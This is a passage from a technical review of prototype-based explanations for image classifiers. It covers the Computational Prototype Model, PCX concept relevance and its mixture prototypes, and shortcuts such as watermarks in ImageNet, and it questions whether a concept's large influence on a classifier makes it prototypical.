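$$z_i = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \omega_{ij} f_j + b_i$$

where $\omega_{ij}$ is the weight of feature $j$ for the class and $b_i$ is a constant. The semantic prototype of the class consists of three lists with one entry per feature: the mean $\mu_{ij}$, the standard deviation $\sigma_{ij}$, and the weight $\omega_{ij}$. The means and standard deviations come only from typical images.

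The large image collections had no typicality ratings, so the researchers used the classifier's confidence instead. In 2019 they counted an image as typical if the network gave its class a probability above 0.99, and in 2021 they set the threshold at 0.98. This is a weak substitute for people's judgements. A network can be almost certain about a mallard picture because of the photographer's mark in the corner, and that picture would then help define the typical mallard.

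The prototypical distance between an image $o$ and the prototype $P_i$ is

$$\delta(o, P_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} |\omega_{ij}|\,|f_j - \mu_{ij}|$$

The weights set how much each deviation adds to the distance. Suppose a flamingo class had only two features, red colour and water, with means of 4 and 3 and weights of 2 and 0.1. A pale flamingo in water, with values of 3 and 3, is 2 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 2 from the prototype. A red flamingo on dry land, with values of 4 and 0, is 2 × 0 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 away. These distances would stay the same even if nearly every flamingo picture showed water and pale birds were common, because the formula includes neither a feature's frequency nor its standard deviation.

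Vidal Pino and colleagues explicitly assume that the learned weights represent each attribute's relevance to the category, so their model treats a heavily weighted feature as a characteristic one. Rosch and Mervis had weighted an attribute by the number of category members that shared it. A classifier's weights depend instead on which features help separate the class from the others in the training set.

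Because of the absolute value, an image can also count as less typical when it has stronger evidence for its class. Suppose the flamingo class had a third feature, a beak like an eagle's, with a weight of −2 and a mean of 0.5. Compared with an image at that mean, an otherwise identical image with no trace of such a beak scores one point higher for "flamingo" but can lie one unit further from the flamingo prototype. The gap between an image's class score and the prototype's score is never larger than the prototypical distance, so an image that scores far above the class average is atypical by definition, even if it shows the bird very clearly.

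The standard deviations mark the edge of the prototype. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most $1/\lambda^2$ of a feature's values lie $\lambda$ or more standard deviations from the mean, so at most a ninth lie three or more away. Vidal Pino and colleagues call this a weak definition of the edge and use it only in a variant of the distance that penalises peripheral images.

### Central and peripheral images

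To test the distance, Vidal Pino and colleagues ranked all the images in a class by it and looked at the five closest and five furthest. They used a network modelled on LeNet for handwritten digits from MNIST, and VGG16 for ImageNet photographs. The closest threes were clearly written and the furthest were hard to read. In ImageNet classes, the closest images were easy to recognise, while in the furthest ones the usual colours, size or shape were hard to make out, or the object had an unusual pose.

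The researchers judged this by eye, and ten images are a small sample of an ImageNet class, which usually has more than a thousand. They acknowledge that a proper test needs images that people have rated for typicality, and they leave building such a data set to future work.

Vidal Pino and colleagues also compared the distance with the class score, which earlier research had proposed as a sign of typicality. The correlation was weak, with coefficients between −0.3 and 0.3 across MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet. Among ImageNet's Persian cats, one of the five closest images and one of the five furthest both had a class score of about 2, although they looked very different. Images at the same distance but with different scores looked about equally typical. They conclude that the score is an unreliable measure of typicality and that the distance is a better one. But they had selected the typical images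 using the network's confidence, which comes from the same scores.

The 2021 paper adds a practical test. Vidal Pino and colleagues replaced the final layer of several classifiers with one that converts prototypical distances into probabilities:

$$P(c_i \mid o) = \frac{e^{-\delta(o,P_i)}}{\sum_k e^{-\delta(o,P_k)}}$$

On CIFAR-10, a small network with the usual final layer had an average accuracy of 69.5% over ten training runs. With the new layer, accuracy was 73.4% after training from scratch and 75.8% when training started from existing weights. In the "freezing" version, which presumably kept the earlier layers fixed, accuracy was only 64.5%. The gains therefore seem to depend on retraining the features to suit the distance. These results are evidence that distance can work as a classification rule, but not that the original network's weights measure typicality.

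The score and the distance can also be combined into a short description of each image. When ImageNet pictures were grouped by this description, the groups scored 0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the true classes, compared with 0.88 for groups based on VGG16's activations. However, the description uses the prototype of the class the network predicts, so it already contains information about the predicted label, which makes the grouping easier.

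### From activations to relevance

Each term of the prototypical distance corresponds to one feature, so the largest terms show which features make an image unusual. The absolute value removes the sign, so the terms don't show whether the image has too much or too little of a feature. Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX) keeps the sign and attaches example pictures to each concept.

The two methods are more similar than they look. In the last layer, feature $j$ contributes $\omega_{ij} f_j$ to the class score, and $|\omega_{ij}||f_j - \mu_{ij}|$ is exactly the difference between this contribution and its average. The Computational Prototype Model therefore compares contributions to a prediction, as PCX does. PCX can do so in any layer and with several centres for a class. Dreyer and colleagues apply it in four steps:

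1. Choose a layer of the trained network. For every training picture of a class, calculate how relevant each neuron was to the class score. In a convolutional layer, add up the relevance of each feature map over all positions. Divide the results by the sum of their absolute values. This gives the concept relevance vector $\boldsymbol{\nu}$, with one entry per concept.
2. Fit a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the vectors of the class. Each Gaussian has a mean and a covariance matrix, which describes how much the concepts vary and which ones vary together.
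3. Take the mean of each Gaussian as a prototype. The mean usually doesn't coincide with any real picture, so the training picture with the closest vector illustrates it.
4. For a new prediction, calculate the concept relevance vector, its likelihood under the mixture for the class, and its difference from the closest prototype.

The relevance in the first step comes from Layer-wise Relevance Propagation. If neuron $i$ contributes $z_{ij}$ to neuron $j$ in the next layer, it receives a proportional part of that neuron's relevance:

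$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\, R_j$$

In practice, a small number $\varepsilon$ in the denominator prevents division by values close to zero. Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 8 and receives contributions of 3 and 1 from two neurons below it. Those neurons get relevances of 6 and 2. If the contributions are instead 3 and −1, the relevances are 12 and −4, so a concept can also be evidence against a class.

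The mixture for class $k$ is

$$p^k(\boldsymbol{\nu}) = \sum_i \lambda_i^k\, \mathcal{N}(\boldsymbol{\nu};\, \boldsymbol{\mu}_i^k, \boldsymbol{\Sigma}_i^k)$$

where $\boldsymbol{\mu}_i^k$ and $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}_i^k$ are the mean and covariance matrix of Gaussian $i$, and the weights $\lambda_i^k$ sum to one. PCX scores a prediction by $\log p^k(\boldsymbol{\nu})$. A low value means that the network rarely uses this mixture of concepts when it predicts the class.

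### Distance from a class mean with two concepts

Suppose a network's flamingo predictions form a single Gaussian, and we consider only two concepts. Red colour contributes 30% of the relevance on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and water contributes 10%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The table compares three invented predictions with these averages. For the last column, we divide each difference by that concept's standard deviation before combining them.

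| Prediction | Red colour | Water | Differences from the mean | Plain distance | Distance in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 25% | −10 and +15 | 18.0 | 3.2 |
| B | 45% | 10% | +15 and 0 | 15.0 | 1.5 |
| C | 30% | 25% | 0 and +15 | 15.0 | 3.0 |

For prediction A, the plain (Euclidean) distance is $\sqrt{10^2 + 15^2} \approx 18.0$. In standard deviations, the differences are −1 and +3, which gives a distance of $\sqrt{1^2 + 3^2} \approx 3.2$. B and C are equally far from the mean in Euclidean distance, but B is much less unusual than C because the contribution of red colour varies more between flamingo pictures than the contribution of water. The Gaussian density at B is about 29 times that at C.

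The covariance matrix also accounts for how concepts vary together. Suppose red and water have a correlation of −0.5, so predictions with more water tend to have less red. Prediction A follows this pattern, and its distance is then 3.1. A prediction with 40% red and 25% water deviates by the same amounts but doesn't follow the pattern, so its distance is 4.2. This corrected measure is called the Mahalanobis distance.

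Dreyer and colleagues use the signed differences to sort the concepts within a prediction. They call a concept overused if its relevance is well above the prototype's, underused if it is well below, and similar if the difference is small. In prediction A, water is overused and red colour is underused.

Because PCX uses each concept's share of the total, a concept can look underused only because another contributes more. Suppose red contributes 3 points to a typical flamingo score, water 1, and everything else 6. If water rises to 4 and nothing else changes, red falls from 30% of the total to 23%, although it still contributes 3 points.

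### The flamingo and other unusual predictions

The paper's flamingo prediction overuses water and underuses red colour. Its likelihood is slightly below the usual range for its class, probably because the background has an unusual amount of water and the bird is pale. The closest prototype represents flamingos standing in water.

An unusual prediction can still be correct. In one ImageNet example, VGG-16 recognises an ostrich behind a fence, but the likelihood is low because the fence is highly relevant and concepts for the shape of the head are missing. In another, ResNet-18 recognises a tiger cat sleeping on a jaguar-patterned blanket. The network overuses jaguar-like concepts and underuses a concept for cats' eyes and heads, which makes sense because the cat's eyes are closed.

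PCX therefore sorts predictions, and the Computational Prototype Model sorts images. Neither produces a fixed list of a class's prototypical and non-prototypical concepts. A concept receives a label only by comparison with a prototype, and the label can change with the picture. Water could be overused in one flamingo prediction, underused in another, and used as expected in a third. Its label could also change within one prediction if we compared it with the prototype for flying flamingos instead of the one for flamingos in water.

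An analyst can also list the concepts with the highest average relevance in a prototype, which Dreyer and colleagues describe as its characteristic concepts. This is closer to a list of the class's central concepts, but it ranks them by average influence rather than by how close a prediction is to the usual pattern.

### Relevance compared with activation

Dreyer and colleagues fitted the mixtures to relevance vectors, although activations are easier to calculate. To test whether relevance describes a class better, they built prototypes for 20 ImageNet classes from each kind of vector. Each cell gives the results for VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0, averaged over several layers. Higher values are better.

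| Measure | Relevance | Highest activation | Average activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 12.2 / 14.2 / 7.4 | 11.9 / 12.5 / 6.3 | 11.1 / 13.1 / 5.9 |
| Stability | 91.7 / 90.6 / 96.1 | 99.3 / 99.2 / 99.1 | 98.7 / 98.8 / 92.8 |
| Sparseness | 37.1 / 36.6 / 37.0 | 7.1 / 4.9 / 9.8 | 11.4 / 12.2 / 24.0 |
| Coverage | 56.4 / 66.5 / 71.3 | 27.5 / 39.5 / 36.1 | 24.8 / 41.6 / 36.1 |
| Outlier detection | 70.9 / 78.8 / 82.8 | 54.3 / 57.7 / 57.3 | 55.8 / 60.8 / 60.2 |

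To test faithfulness, the researchers removed concepts in order of importance to the nearest prototype and measured how much the class score changed. Relevance does better in all three networks, but its advantage over the highest activation is only 3% in VGG-16 and at most 17% in the other two. Because the prototype is an average over many pictures, this test measures whether a general ranking of concepts suits individual predictions.

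Activation scores higher on stability, the similarity between prototypes from different subsets of the data, but this is weaker evidence in its favor than it seems. Its low sparseness scores mean that its prototypes have nearly equal values for all concepts, and any two such prototypes will be similar.

The differences are much larger in the last two tests. The coverage test measures how often PCX assigns a picture to the right one of eight related classes, such as eight kinds of cat, using only the prototypes. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The outlier detection test measures how well PCX recognises pictures from other classes of the same family, and guessing would score 50. Activation is only slightly better than guessing on this test, so distance in activation space would be a poor guide to which predictions are unusual.

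### Classes with several typical forms

A single centre can be misleading if a class has more than one typical form. Suppose water contributes 40% to the prediction for half of all flamingo pictures and nothing for the other half. The average contribution is then 20%, which is not close to the value for any picture. The Computational Prototype Model has this problem because it uses only one centre per class.

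With several Gaussians, PCX can give each form of a class its own prototype. *Prototypical Concept-based Explanations*, a summary of the method from Fraunhofer HHI, the institute where PCX originated, gives the example of a dog class in which one prototype corresponds to a particular breed. Dreyer and colleagues found separate prototypes for brown, white and black hens, and for polar bears on ice, in water and against a grey background. When they used a single prototype for fireboats, it showed boats spraying a little water, while using two or four prototypes separated boats that were spraying from boats that were not.

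The analyst has to choose the number of prototypes. In tests, coverage, outlier detection and sparseness improved as the number rose, but stability fell. Faithfulness hardly changed with the number of prototypes when the researchers measured it by removing all the concepts in turn, but it rose when they removed only the most relevant 10%. Using more prototypes also gives people more to inspect.

The amount of data also limits these methods. CUB-200 has about 30 training pictures per bird species. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 feature maps, so a full covariance matrix has 131,328 separate entries, far more than 30 pictures can determine. Even an ImageNet class with 1,300 pictures would have only about 160 for each of eight prototypes. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates become unstable with few pictures, and they leave choosing the number of prototypes automatically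 to future work.

The number of prototypes also affects what counts as unusual. ImageNet's "carton" class includes a group of pictures of cats sitting in cartons. With few prototypes, the predictions for these pictures lie far from the centre and look like outliers. If more prototypes are used, the cat pictures get their own, and cat features become part of a usual way to recognise a carton.

### Shortcuts and errors in the training data

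The network used a shortcut for the pictures of cats in cartons. It used cat features as evidence for "carton" and gave these pictures a high probability for that class. Dreyer and colleagues found similar links between tennis balls and dogs, buckets and cats, and white wolves and fences.

Shortcuts can appear in prototypes as well as in outliers. The most characteristic concept of the "carton" prototype was a grey Chinese watermark that covered whole pictures. PCX could therefore rate cartons without the watermark as unusual and pictures with it as normal. A prototype describes what the network usually does, so a person still has to decide whether that is reasonable.

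Prototypes also revealed labelling errors in ImageNet, which probably arose because the images were collected through keyword searches. The "tiger cat" class contained tigers, the "passenger car" class, meant for railway carriages, contained buses and cars, and the "lacewing" class contained Leopard Lacewing butterflies, which are a different kind of insect. There were enough tigers to form a prototype. The closest prototype to the sleeping tiger cat was a tiger, so the cat was being compared with a mislabelled animal.

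Other prototypes came from flawed images. Many images of milk cans, Windsor ties and red-breasted mergansers were low-resolution, and the networks had learned to use blur as evidence for these classes. For the pickelhaube, a spiked German helmet, one prototype showed men in uniform whose heads were missing because preprocessing had cropped the images. The network relied on the uniform instead of the helmet.

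### Pictures from outside the training data

A network assigns one of its classes to every picture, even one that shows none of them. Dreyer and colleagues tested whether PCX could detect such pictures, using unrelated collections that included scenes and textures. The table shows the average score over three networks and four collections, where 100 is perfect and 50 is no better than chance.

| Method | Trained on CUB-200 | Trained on CIFAR-10 | Trained on ImageNet |
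|---|---|---|---|
| PCX, likelihood | 98.0 | 87.2 | 99.1 |
| PCX, Euclidean distance | 97.1 | 80.9 | 98.8 |
| Energy | 87.4 | 89.5 | 99.6 |
| Highest class probability | 92.0 | 85.5 | 95.9 |
| Mahalanobis distance, activations | 80.8 | 64.7 | 84.3 |

PCX was the best method for the networks trained on CUB-200, a dataset of bird images, while Energy, which combines all the class scores into one number, was slightly better for the others. Energy's low average on CUB-200 comes mostly from EfficientNet. With VGG-16 and ResNet-18, PCX led by only about three points. All these tests used one prototype per class, so they provide no evidence that using several helps.

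The Mahalanobis method also measures distance from class centres, but it uses activations. Its weak results fit the finding that relevance separates classes better than activations do. They may also reflect problems estimating the covariance, since the method scored only 16.9 on one collection with VGG-16, far worse than chance.

Inspecting the concepts can reveal a problem that the score misses. VGG-16 labelled a blurred scene as a Windsor tie, and PCX rated the prediction as normal because blur was highly relevant both in the picture and in one of the prototypes. The list of concepts showed that the network relied on blur.

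### Extensions since 2025

*Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) builds a distance into the classifier. A concept bottleneck model first predicts whether a picture contains each concept on a list, and then uses only these predictions to choose a class. Here, each class has a learned prototype of zeros and ones that records which concepts belong to it, and the model chooses the class with the closest prototype. The mismatch for concept $k$ and class $j$ is

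$$\delta_k = |\hat{c}_k - p_{jk}|$$

where $\hat{c}_k$ is the predicted value and $p_{jk}$ is the prototype's entry. If the flamingo prototype has a 1 for red colour and the model predicts 0.3 for a picture, the mismatch is 0.7.

Unlike PCX, this method gives every concept a fixed status for each class. But it describes which concepts are present, not how strongly each one affects a prediction. Its prototypes also contain only zeros and ones, so they cannot show that water appears in only some pictures of ducks.

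*Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (Heydari, Said and colleagues, 2026) extends PCX beyond classification. It applies PCX to drone pictures of floods, using PIDNet, which marks flooded areas, and YOLOv6s6, which draws boxes around cars. Each marked area or box gets its own concept relevance vector. In a deletion test on 100 pictures, ranking by relevance did much better than ranking by activation, which was only slightly better than random. Two simpler gradient-based methods also did well, so the advantage doesn't depend on Layer-wise Relevance Propagation.

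The researchers could distinguish long, narrow floods from flooded plains and streets with ten prototypes for floods. They used four for cars and found white cars, dark cars, red ambulances and a group of blurred cars. The blurred group made up 11% of the training examples, and its cosine similarity to the average car was −0.98. Heydari and colleagues describe the usual concepts as underused in this group and suggest warning users about predictions that fall into it. A similarity so close to −1 suggests a more drastic difference than underuse, because it means most of the relevance has the opposite sign from the average.

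In Heydari and colleagues' most useful example, the network mistook a window on a roof for a white car. PCX flagged the prediction as an outlier because the network overused a concept for the side windows of white vehicles. On its own, a strong response to car windows might have looked like good evidence for a car. Heydari and colleagues present only this case in detail, and they don't report how many of the network's other false detections PCX flagged or how many correct detections it flagged by mistake.

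## Does a large influence make a concept prototypical?

In PCX, a concept can dominate a prediction and still be unusual for its class. A method that sorts concepts by influence alone cannot describe such a case, because it counts the strongest concepts as the central ones. Quanshi Zhang's group links strong interactions with prototypical concepts but gives no criterion for the link, so a reader has to reconstruct the argument. It seems to need four premises:

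1. What separates a class from other classes is typical of it.
2. What has a strong effect when present is common in the class.
3. What the network relies on belongs to the category.
4. What has little influence is peripheral.

Premises 1 to 3 are reasons to call an influential concept prototypical. Premise 4 is needed to call the remaining concepts non-prototypical, and it could be false even if the other three were true.

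### Telling zebras from horses

Distinctive features are often typical ones. Rosch and Mervis proposed that an item's prototypicality depends on the total cue validity of its attributes, so an item should be a clear example of its category if many of its attributes point to that category and few point to others. Stripes, for example, are a very good clue that an animal is a zebra, and they are probably the first feature most people would name.

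However, total cue validity describes a whole item, and a typical item can have typical features with low cue validity. Suppose a classifier has learned to distinguish zebras from horses using equal numbers of pictures of each. The percentages are invented.

| Feature | Zebra pictures that show it | Horse pictures that show it | Cue validity for "zebra" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 98% | 2% | 0.98 |
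| Four legs | 95% | 95% | 0.50 |
| Safari vehicle | 5% | 0.1% | 0.98 |

With equal numbers of pictures, the cue validity of four legs is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.95) = 0.5. Four legs are almost as common in zebra pictures as stripes, but seeing them leaves the odds between the two animals unchanged. Not seeing them doesn't help either, since at least one leg is hidden in 5% of the pictures in each class. The legs therefore have little influence on a well-trained classifier, and masking them would barely change its score, even though they are characteristic of zebras.

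The premise is the converse, that features which separate classes are typical. The safari vehicle is an exception, as is the photographer's mark in the mallard pictures.

There is some evidence that people also neglect typical features when their task is to tell categories apart. *Diagnosticity in Category Learning by Classification and Inference* (Chin-Parker and Ross, 2002) compared two ways of learning. People who learned by classifying items became very sensitive to how well a feature distinguished the categories, and prototypicality had no effect on them once the study controlled for this. People who learned by inference, which means predicting a missing feature of an item whose category they knew, were less sensitive to how well a feature distinguished the categories but did respond to prototypicality. Image classifiers learn by classifying, so we should expect them to resemble the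 first group.

### Prototypes near and far from the class boundary

A network can learn both highly distinctive prototypes and prototypes that resemble those of other classes. In *Learning Support and Trivial Prototypes for Interpretable Image Classification* (2023), Wang, Liu and colleagues built a version of ProtoPNet with one branch for each kind. ProtoPNet's usual training pushes prototypes far from the class boundary, which is where the classifier is undecided between classes. Wang and colleagues call these prototypes trivial because they capture features that are easy to learn. The other branch learns support prototypes, which lie close to the boundary. They are named after the support vector machine, an older type of classifier that sets its boundary using the training examples closest to it.

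For every pair of classes, an extra training term in the support branch makes the two least similar prototypes, one from each class, more alike. The extra term in the trivial branch makes the two most similar prototypes less alike. In a VGG-19 network trained on cropped bird pictures, the average cosine distance between prototypes of different classes was 0.73 for support prototypes and 1.00 for trivial ones.

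In a test with five bird species, the support prototypes covered parts such as the head and belly, while some trivial prototypes for the Laysan albatross and the sooty albatross covered the sea. This is evidence against the idea that separation implies typicality, since the trivial prototypes should then show the more characteristic parts of each bird. Wang and colleagues suggest that the network may treat the background as an easy pattern. They also measured where the prototypes were active in uncropped CUB-200 pictures, again with VGG-19.

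| Measure | Trivial only | Support only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 79.5 | 80.0 | 80.2 |
| Share of activation on the bird (%) | 63.1 | 63.9 | 66.4 |
| Average activation outside the bird, relative to inside (%) | 34.5 | 28.7 | 28.1 |

Support prototypes had a larger share of their activation on the bird, but the difference was less than one percentage point. The experiment is also only a partial test of the premise. Both branches learn from class labels, so training does not encourage either to learn a feature like the zebra's legs. A prototype on the bird's body could still show a part that is not typical of the species.

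### A strong watermark and a weaker beak

Training gives some reason to expect strong features to be common, because it adjusts the weights to reduce the total error over all the training pictures, and a feature that helps in many pictures affects this total more often. But a network can still give a large weight to a rare feature if the feature is very reliable.

Suppose a watermark raises the score for a bird species by 3 points and appears in 10% of its pictures. The beak raises the score by 1 point and is visible in 95%. In a picture that shows both, the watermark is three times as influential as the beak. Averaged over all the species' pictures, the watermark contributes 3 × 0.10 = 0.3 points and the beak 1 × 0.95 = 0.95, so the beak is about three times as influential. The watermark could therefore come first in a ranking based on single pictures despite ranking below the beak for the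 whole class.

Li, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Instance-wise or Class-wise?*, calculate a concept's importance both for a single picture and for a whole class. Their method, CONE-SHAP, cuts pictures into segments and groups similar segments into concepts. It estimates each concept's contribution to each picture's classification with a simplified Shapley value, then averages these contributions over the class. They point out that earlier methods gave a steering wheel the same importance in every picture of a car, even where none was visible.

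One of their tests shows how easily the order can change. To check whether importance scores are faithful, they remove a concept $C_i$ from all $n$ pictures of a class, calculate the average fall in the output, and divide it by the number of segments $|C_i|$ that belong to the concept:

$$\tilde{\varphi}(C_i) = \frac{1}{|C_i|} \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left[f(x_j) - f(x_j \setminus C_i)\right]$$

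In 1,000 pictures of the bird species, with one segment for each visible beak or watermark, the watermark scores 0.3 / 100 = 0.003 and the beak scores 0.95 / 950 = 0.001, so the watermark again ranks higher. Li and colleagues divide by the number of segments because that number varies between concepts, but the division also cancels the beak's advantage of being common.

Averaging a concept's influence over the class does not measure how common the concept is either. An analyst has to count the pictures that contain it. A watermark with an influence of 10 points in 10% of the pictures would have an average influence of 1.0 and rank above the beak, even though it would still appear in only 10% of the pictures.

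### Parts of the object and parts of the scene

An accurate classifier probably relies mostly on the object itself. Two studies of ImageNet provide the best evidence for this and for exceptions to it. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) distinguishes core features, which are always part of the object, from spurious features, which tend to occur with the object but are not part of it.

They used a ResNet-50 trained to resist small, misleading changes to its input, because the neurons of such networks often match patterns that people can recognise. For each class, they multiplied each neuron's average activation by its weight in the class score and kept the five neurons with the highest results. Five online workers then looked at the pictures that activated each neuron most, with the relevant regions highlighted, and decided by majority vote whether the neuron responded to the main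 object, a separate object or the background. Because the ranking uses an average over the class, a strong but rare watermark would usually rank low, and any spurious features near the top are there despite the averaging.

Singla and Feizi examined 232 classes and found that 160 of 1,160 influential features were spurious. Spurious features were most common among those ranked fourth and fifth by influence, which suggests that more influential features are somewhat more likely to be core. But at every rank, at least 19 classes had a spurious feature.

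*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the study to all 1,000 classes. Of the 5,000 most influential features, five per class, 4,370 were core and 630 were spurious. The premise therefore held for about 87% of them in this network. However, 357 classes had at least one spurious feature among their five, and in 15 classes all five were spurious. A neuron that probably responds to mountains was core for volcanoes and valleys but spurious for marmots and the Alpine ibex.

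Singla and Feizi also tested how much a standard ResNet-50 depended on these features, by adding noise to the regions that showed them. The network classified 95.4% of the drake pictures correctly. Noise on any spurious feature, such as water, reduced its accuracy by at least 41.5%, while noise on any core feature, such as the head, reduced it by at most 4.6%. In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious feature, noise on at least one spurious feature caused a drop at least 20% larger than noise on some core feature did.

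The first study also compared core and spurious regions across all classes and found similar drops in accuracy. Singla and colleagues later noted that this comparison was flawed because it used different pictures for the two kinds of region and the regions could overlap. In the second study, they used the same pictures for both and treated everything outside the core region as spurious. A ResNet-50 with ordinary training had 74.4% accuracy on clean pictures, 52.0% with noise outside the core region and 12.1% with noise inside it. This network depended far more on the object than on its surroundings, so the drake is an exception.

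Networks also differ in how much they rely on the object. To compare 42 networks, Singla and colleagues divided the gap between each network's two noisy accuracies by the largest gap possible given its overall resistance to noise. This ratio averaged 0.41 for convolutional networks and 0.23 for vision transformers, so the transformers relied relatively more on the surroundings.

They also changed this reliance through training. They added noise outside the core regions in some training batches and penalised the network for sensitivity to those regions. Accuracy on images with noise outside the core regions rose from 52.0% to 63.9%, while accuracy on clean images hardly changed. The categories stayed the same, so a concept's influence partly reflects how the network was trained.

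These studies sort features by whether they are part of the object, not by whether they are typical of it. Water is not part of a drake, but it may appear in most pictures of drakes, which would make it prototypical by recurrence. A flame is not part of a matchstick, but Singla and colleagues acknowledge that it is useful evidence for one. Watermarks are much clearer evidence than water or flames that a large influence does not make a concept prototypical.

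### Shortcuts in recent work

Networks tend to learn shortcuts because shortcuts are simple, according to earlier findings summarised in *Invisible Shortcuts*, a 2026 paper on how cameras leave traces in image data. The paper adds that trained networks often predict the label that usually goes with a shortcut even when a picture contains only the shortcut. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes how this tendency can keep a network from learning core features. If most drake pictures show water, a network can use the water to classify most of them correctly and confidently. The error on those pictures is then close to zero, so they do little to adjust the weights for the bird's head during training. The network may memorise the remaining pictures instead of learning to recognise the head.

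In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) measured how much three vision transformers of the same design rely on an object's surroundings. Each network divides a picture into 196 patches. They removed one patch at a time and recorded how far the network's confidence in the correct class fell. This test needs no baseline value because the network can process a shorter list of patches. They then compared patches outside the box that people had drawn around the object with patches inside it.

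The table gives the averages for 26,317 ImageNet pictures that all three networks classified correctly. A value below 1 means patches inside the box had more influence. In DINO and MAE, a network first learns from unlabeled pictures.

| Training method | Average influence, outside relative to inside | Strongest patch, outside relative to inside |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| DINO | 0.33 | 0.35 |
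| MAE | 0.61 | 0.68 |

A typical patch on the object therefore mattered more than a typical patch elsewhere. But a picture often has more patches outside the box than inside it, so the surroundings as a whole could matter as much as the object. For objects that covered 41 to 80 patches, the supervised network had an average ratio of 0.47. If an object covers 60 patches and the effects simply add up, the other 136 patches would together have about 136 × 0.47 / 60 ≈ 1.07 times its influence.

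In a few classes, the strongest patch was usually outside the box. The average ratio for the supervised network was 4.99 for space bars, 3.84 for pucks and 3.35 for ping-pong balls. In some pictures, the influential patches lay on a watermark. But Kang and colleagues warn that the box is an imperfect guide to what is spurious. For example, ImageNet's space bar pictures look almost the same as its typewriter keyboard pictures. The keys around a space bar lie outside the box, but they would count as prototypical by recurrence because a space bar rarely appears without them.

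A shortcut can also be common and influential. *SwordBench* (2026) describes a test in which every training picture from ten ImageNet classes carried a text watermark for its class. The researchers then put the wrong text on pictures, such as "church" on a tractor. The accuracy of CLIP and SigLIP, which learn from pictures paired with text, fell sharply for some combinations of picture and text. DINOv2, which learns from pictures alone, was less affected. The text had the highest possible category validity in the training pictures, but a watermark is not a characteristic of churches.

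Influential features need not be distinctive either. *UNBOX* (2026), which studies classifiers without access to their inner workings or training data, found that a classifier's "baseball player" class depended more on the surroundings of outdoor sports than on features specific to baseball. As a result, the classifier confused baseball players with classes such as soccer. This is a qualitative example, but it suggests we cannot infer even cue validity from influence.

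Better statistics about the labels would not solve the problem. *FiLoRA* (2026) reports that features with high mutual information with the label are not necessarily core features. Removing the core features and removing the spurious ones had almost the same effect on how well the labels could be separated. This is a difficulty for methods such as COMiX, which select class-defining features by mutual information.

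### Features that can replace each other

It makes sense to ignore concepts that have no effect on the output, especially if the purpose is to explain what a network does. But a concept may have little effect only because another concept provides the same evidence.

The stripes on a zebra's neck and flank may be substitutes, like the dog's two eyes in the earlier example. If either area is enough to raise the zebra score from 0 to 5, masking one leaves the score at 5, while masking both lowers it to 0. The Shapley value more reasonably gives each area 2.5 points. But if any one of ten striped areas is enough, each gets only 0.5 points, less than a watermark that gets 1 point. An analyst who treats all the stripes as one concept would give them 5 points. The influence of a concept therefore depends on how finely the analyst divides the picture.

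This may affect Kang and colleagues' measurements, because they removed only one patch at a time. In the supervised network, the average influence of outside patches relative to inside ones rose from 0.37 for the smallest objects to 0.64 for the largest. A large object has many similar patches, so removing any one of them can have little effect. Boxes around large objects may contain more background, which would also raise the ratio.

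Testing a feature alone, instead of removing it, can underestimate its influence. In an example from Li and colleagues, a guitar's strings are important, but a network cannot distinguish a guitar from a violin without seeing the body. Adding only the strings to a blank picture might therefore have little effect, even if removing them from a complete picture has a large one.

Whole sets of prototypes can be redundant too. Wang and colleagues tested each branch of their trained network separately on cropped bird pictures. The support branch alone was 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points less accurate than the complete network, and the trivial branch alone was 1.1 to 2.1 points less accurate. If we measured influence by removing one branch at a time, each would look nearly dispensable, but the network could not classify anything with both removed.

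Redundancy can also develop between the layers of a network. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, studied cues such as the land or water behind a bird. They ran a classifier on two versions of a picture, one with the cue and one without it. At one layer at a time, they took the activations at the cue's location from the version without the cue and put them into the other version. They then calculated how much of the cue's effect on the class score this removed:

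$$W_l = \frac{z(x) - z_l}{z(x) - z(x^{\setminus q})}$$

Here $z(x)$ is the score for the original picture, $z(x^{\setminus q})$ is the score without the cue, and $z_l$ is the score after the replacement at layer $l$. If removing the water from the picture lowers the score from 10 to 6, but replacing its activations in a late layer lowers it only to 9.6, then $W_l$ is 0.4 / 4 = 0.1.

Wang and Lu found that replacement worked well in early layers but stopped working in later ones, where information about the cue had spread to other locations. Changing the original location therefore no longer removed the cue's effect. An analyst who masks only the corresponding area of a late layer could conclude that the water has little influence, even though removing it from the picture would change the score considerably.

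Low influence, even when measured correctly, is weak evidence that a concept is peripheral. The drake's head had little effect on the ResNet-50, perhaps because the rest of the bird was still visible or because the network had learned to rely on water. The noise was also mild enough to leave the head recognisable. None of these explanations makes the head less typical of a drake.

### When influence is a fair sign

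An analyst can reasonably use a large influence as evidence that a concept is prototypical under these conditions:

- **The influence is an average over the class.** The average should include pictures without the concept, and the analyst should also count how often the concept appears.
- **The other classes are varied.** A classifier that has to distinguish zebras from fish and buses as well as horses has more reason to use the legs.
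- **The surroundings vary within each class.** If the training pictures show drakes on grass, on roads and in the air, water is a less useful shortcut.
- **Interchangeable features count together.** The analyst should remove them as a group, and remove them from the picture itself instead of from one area of a late layer.

These conditions make the concepts at the top of the list more likely to be typical of the class, but other typical concepts can still rank low. For example, a zebra's legs could rank low if most of the other classes were four-legged animals.

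## How can a split into prototypical and peripheral concepts be checked?

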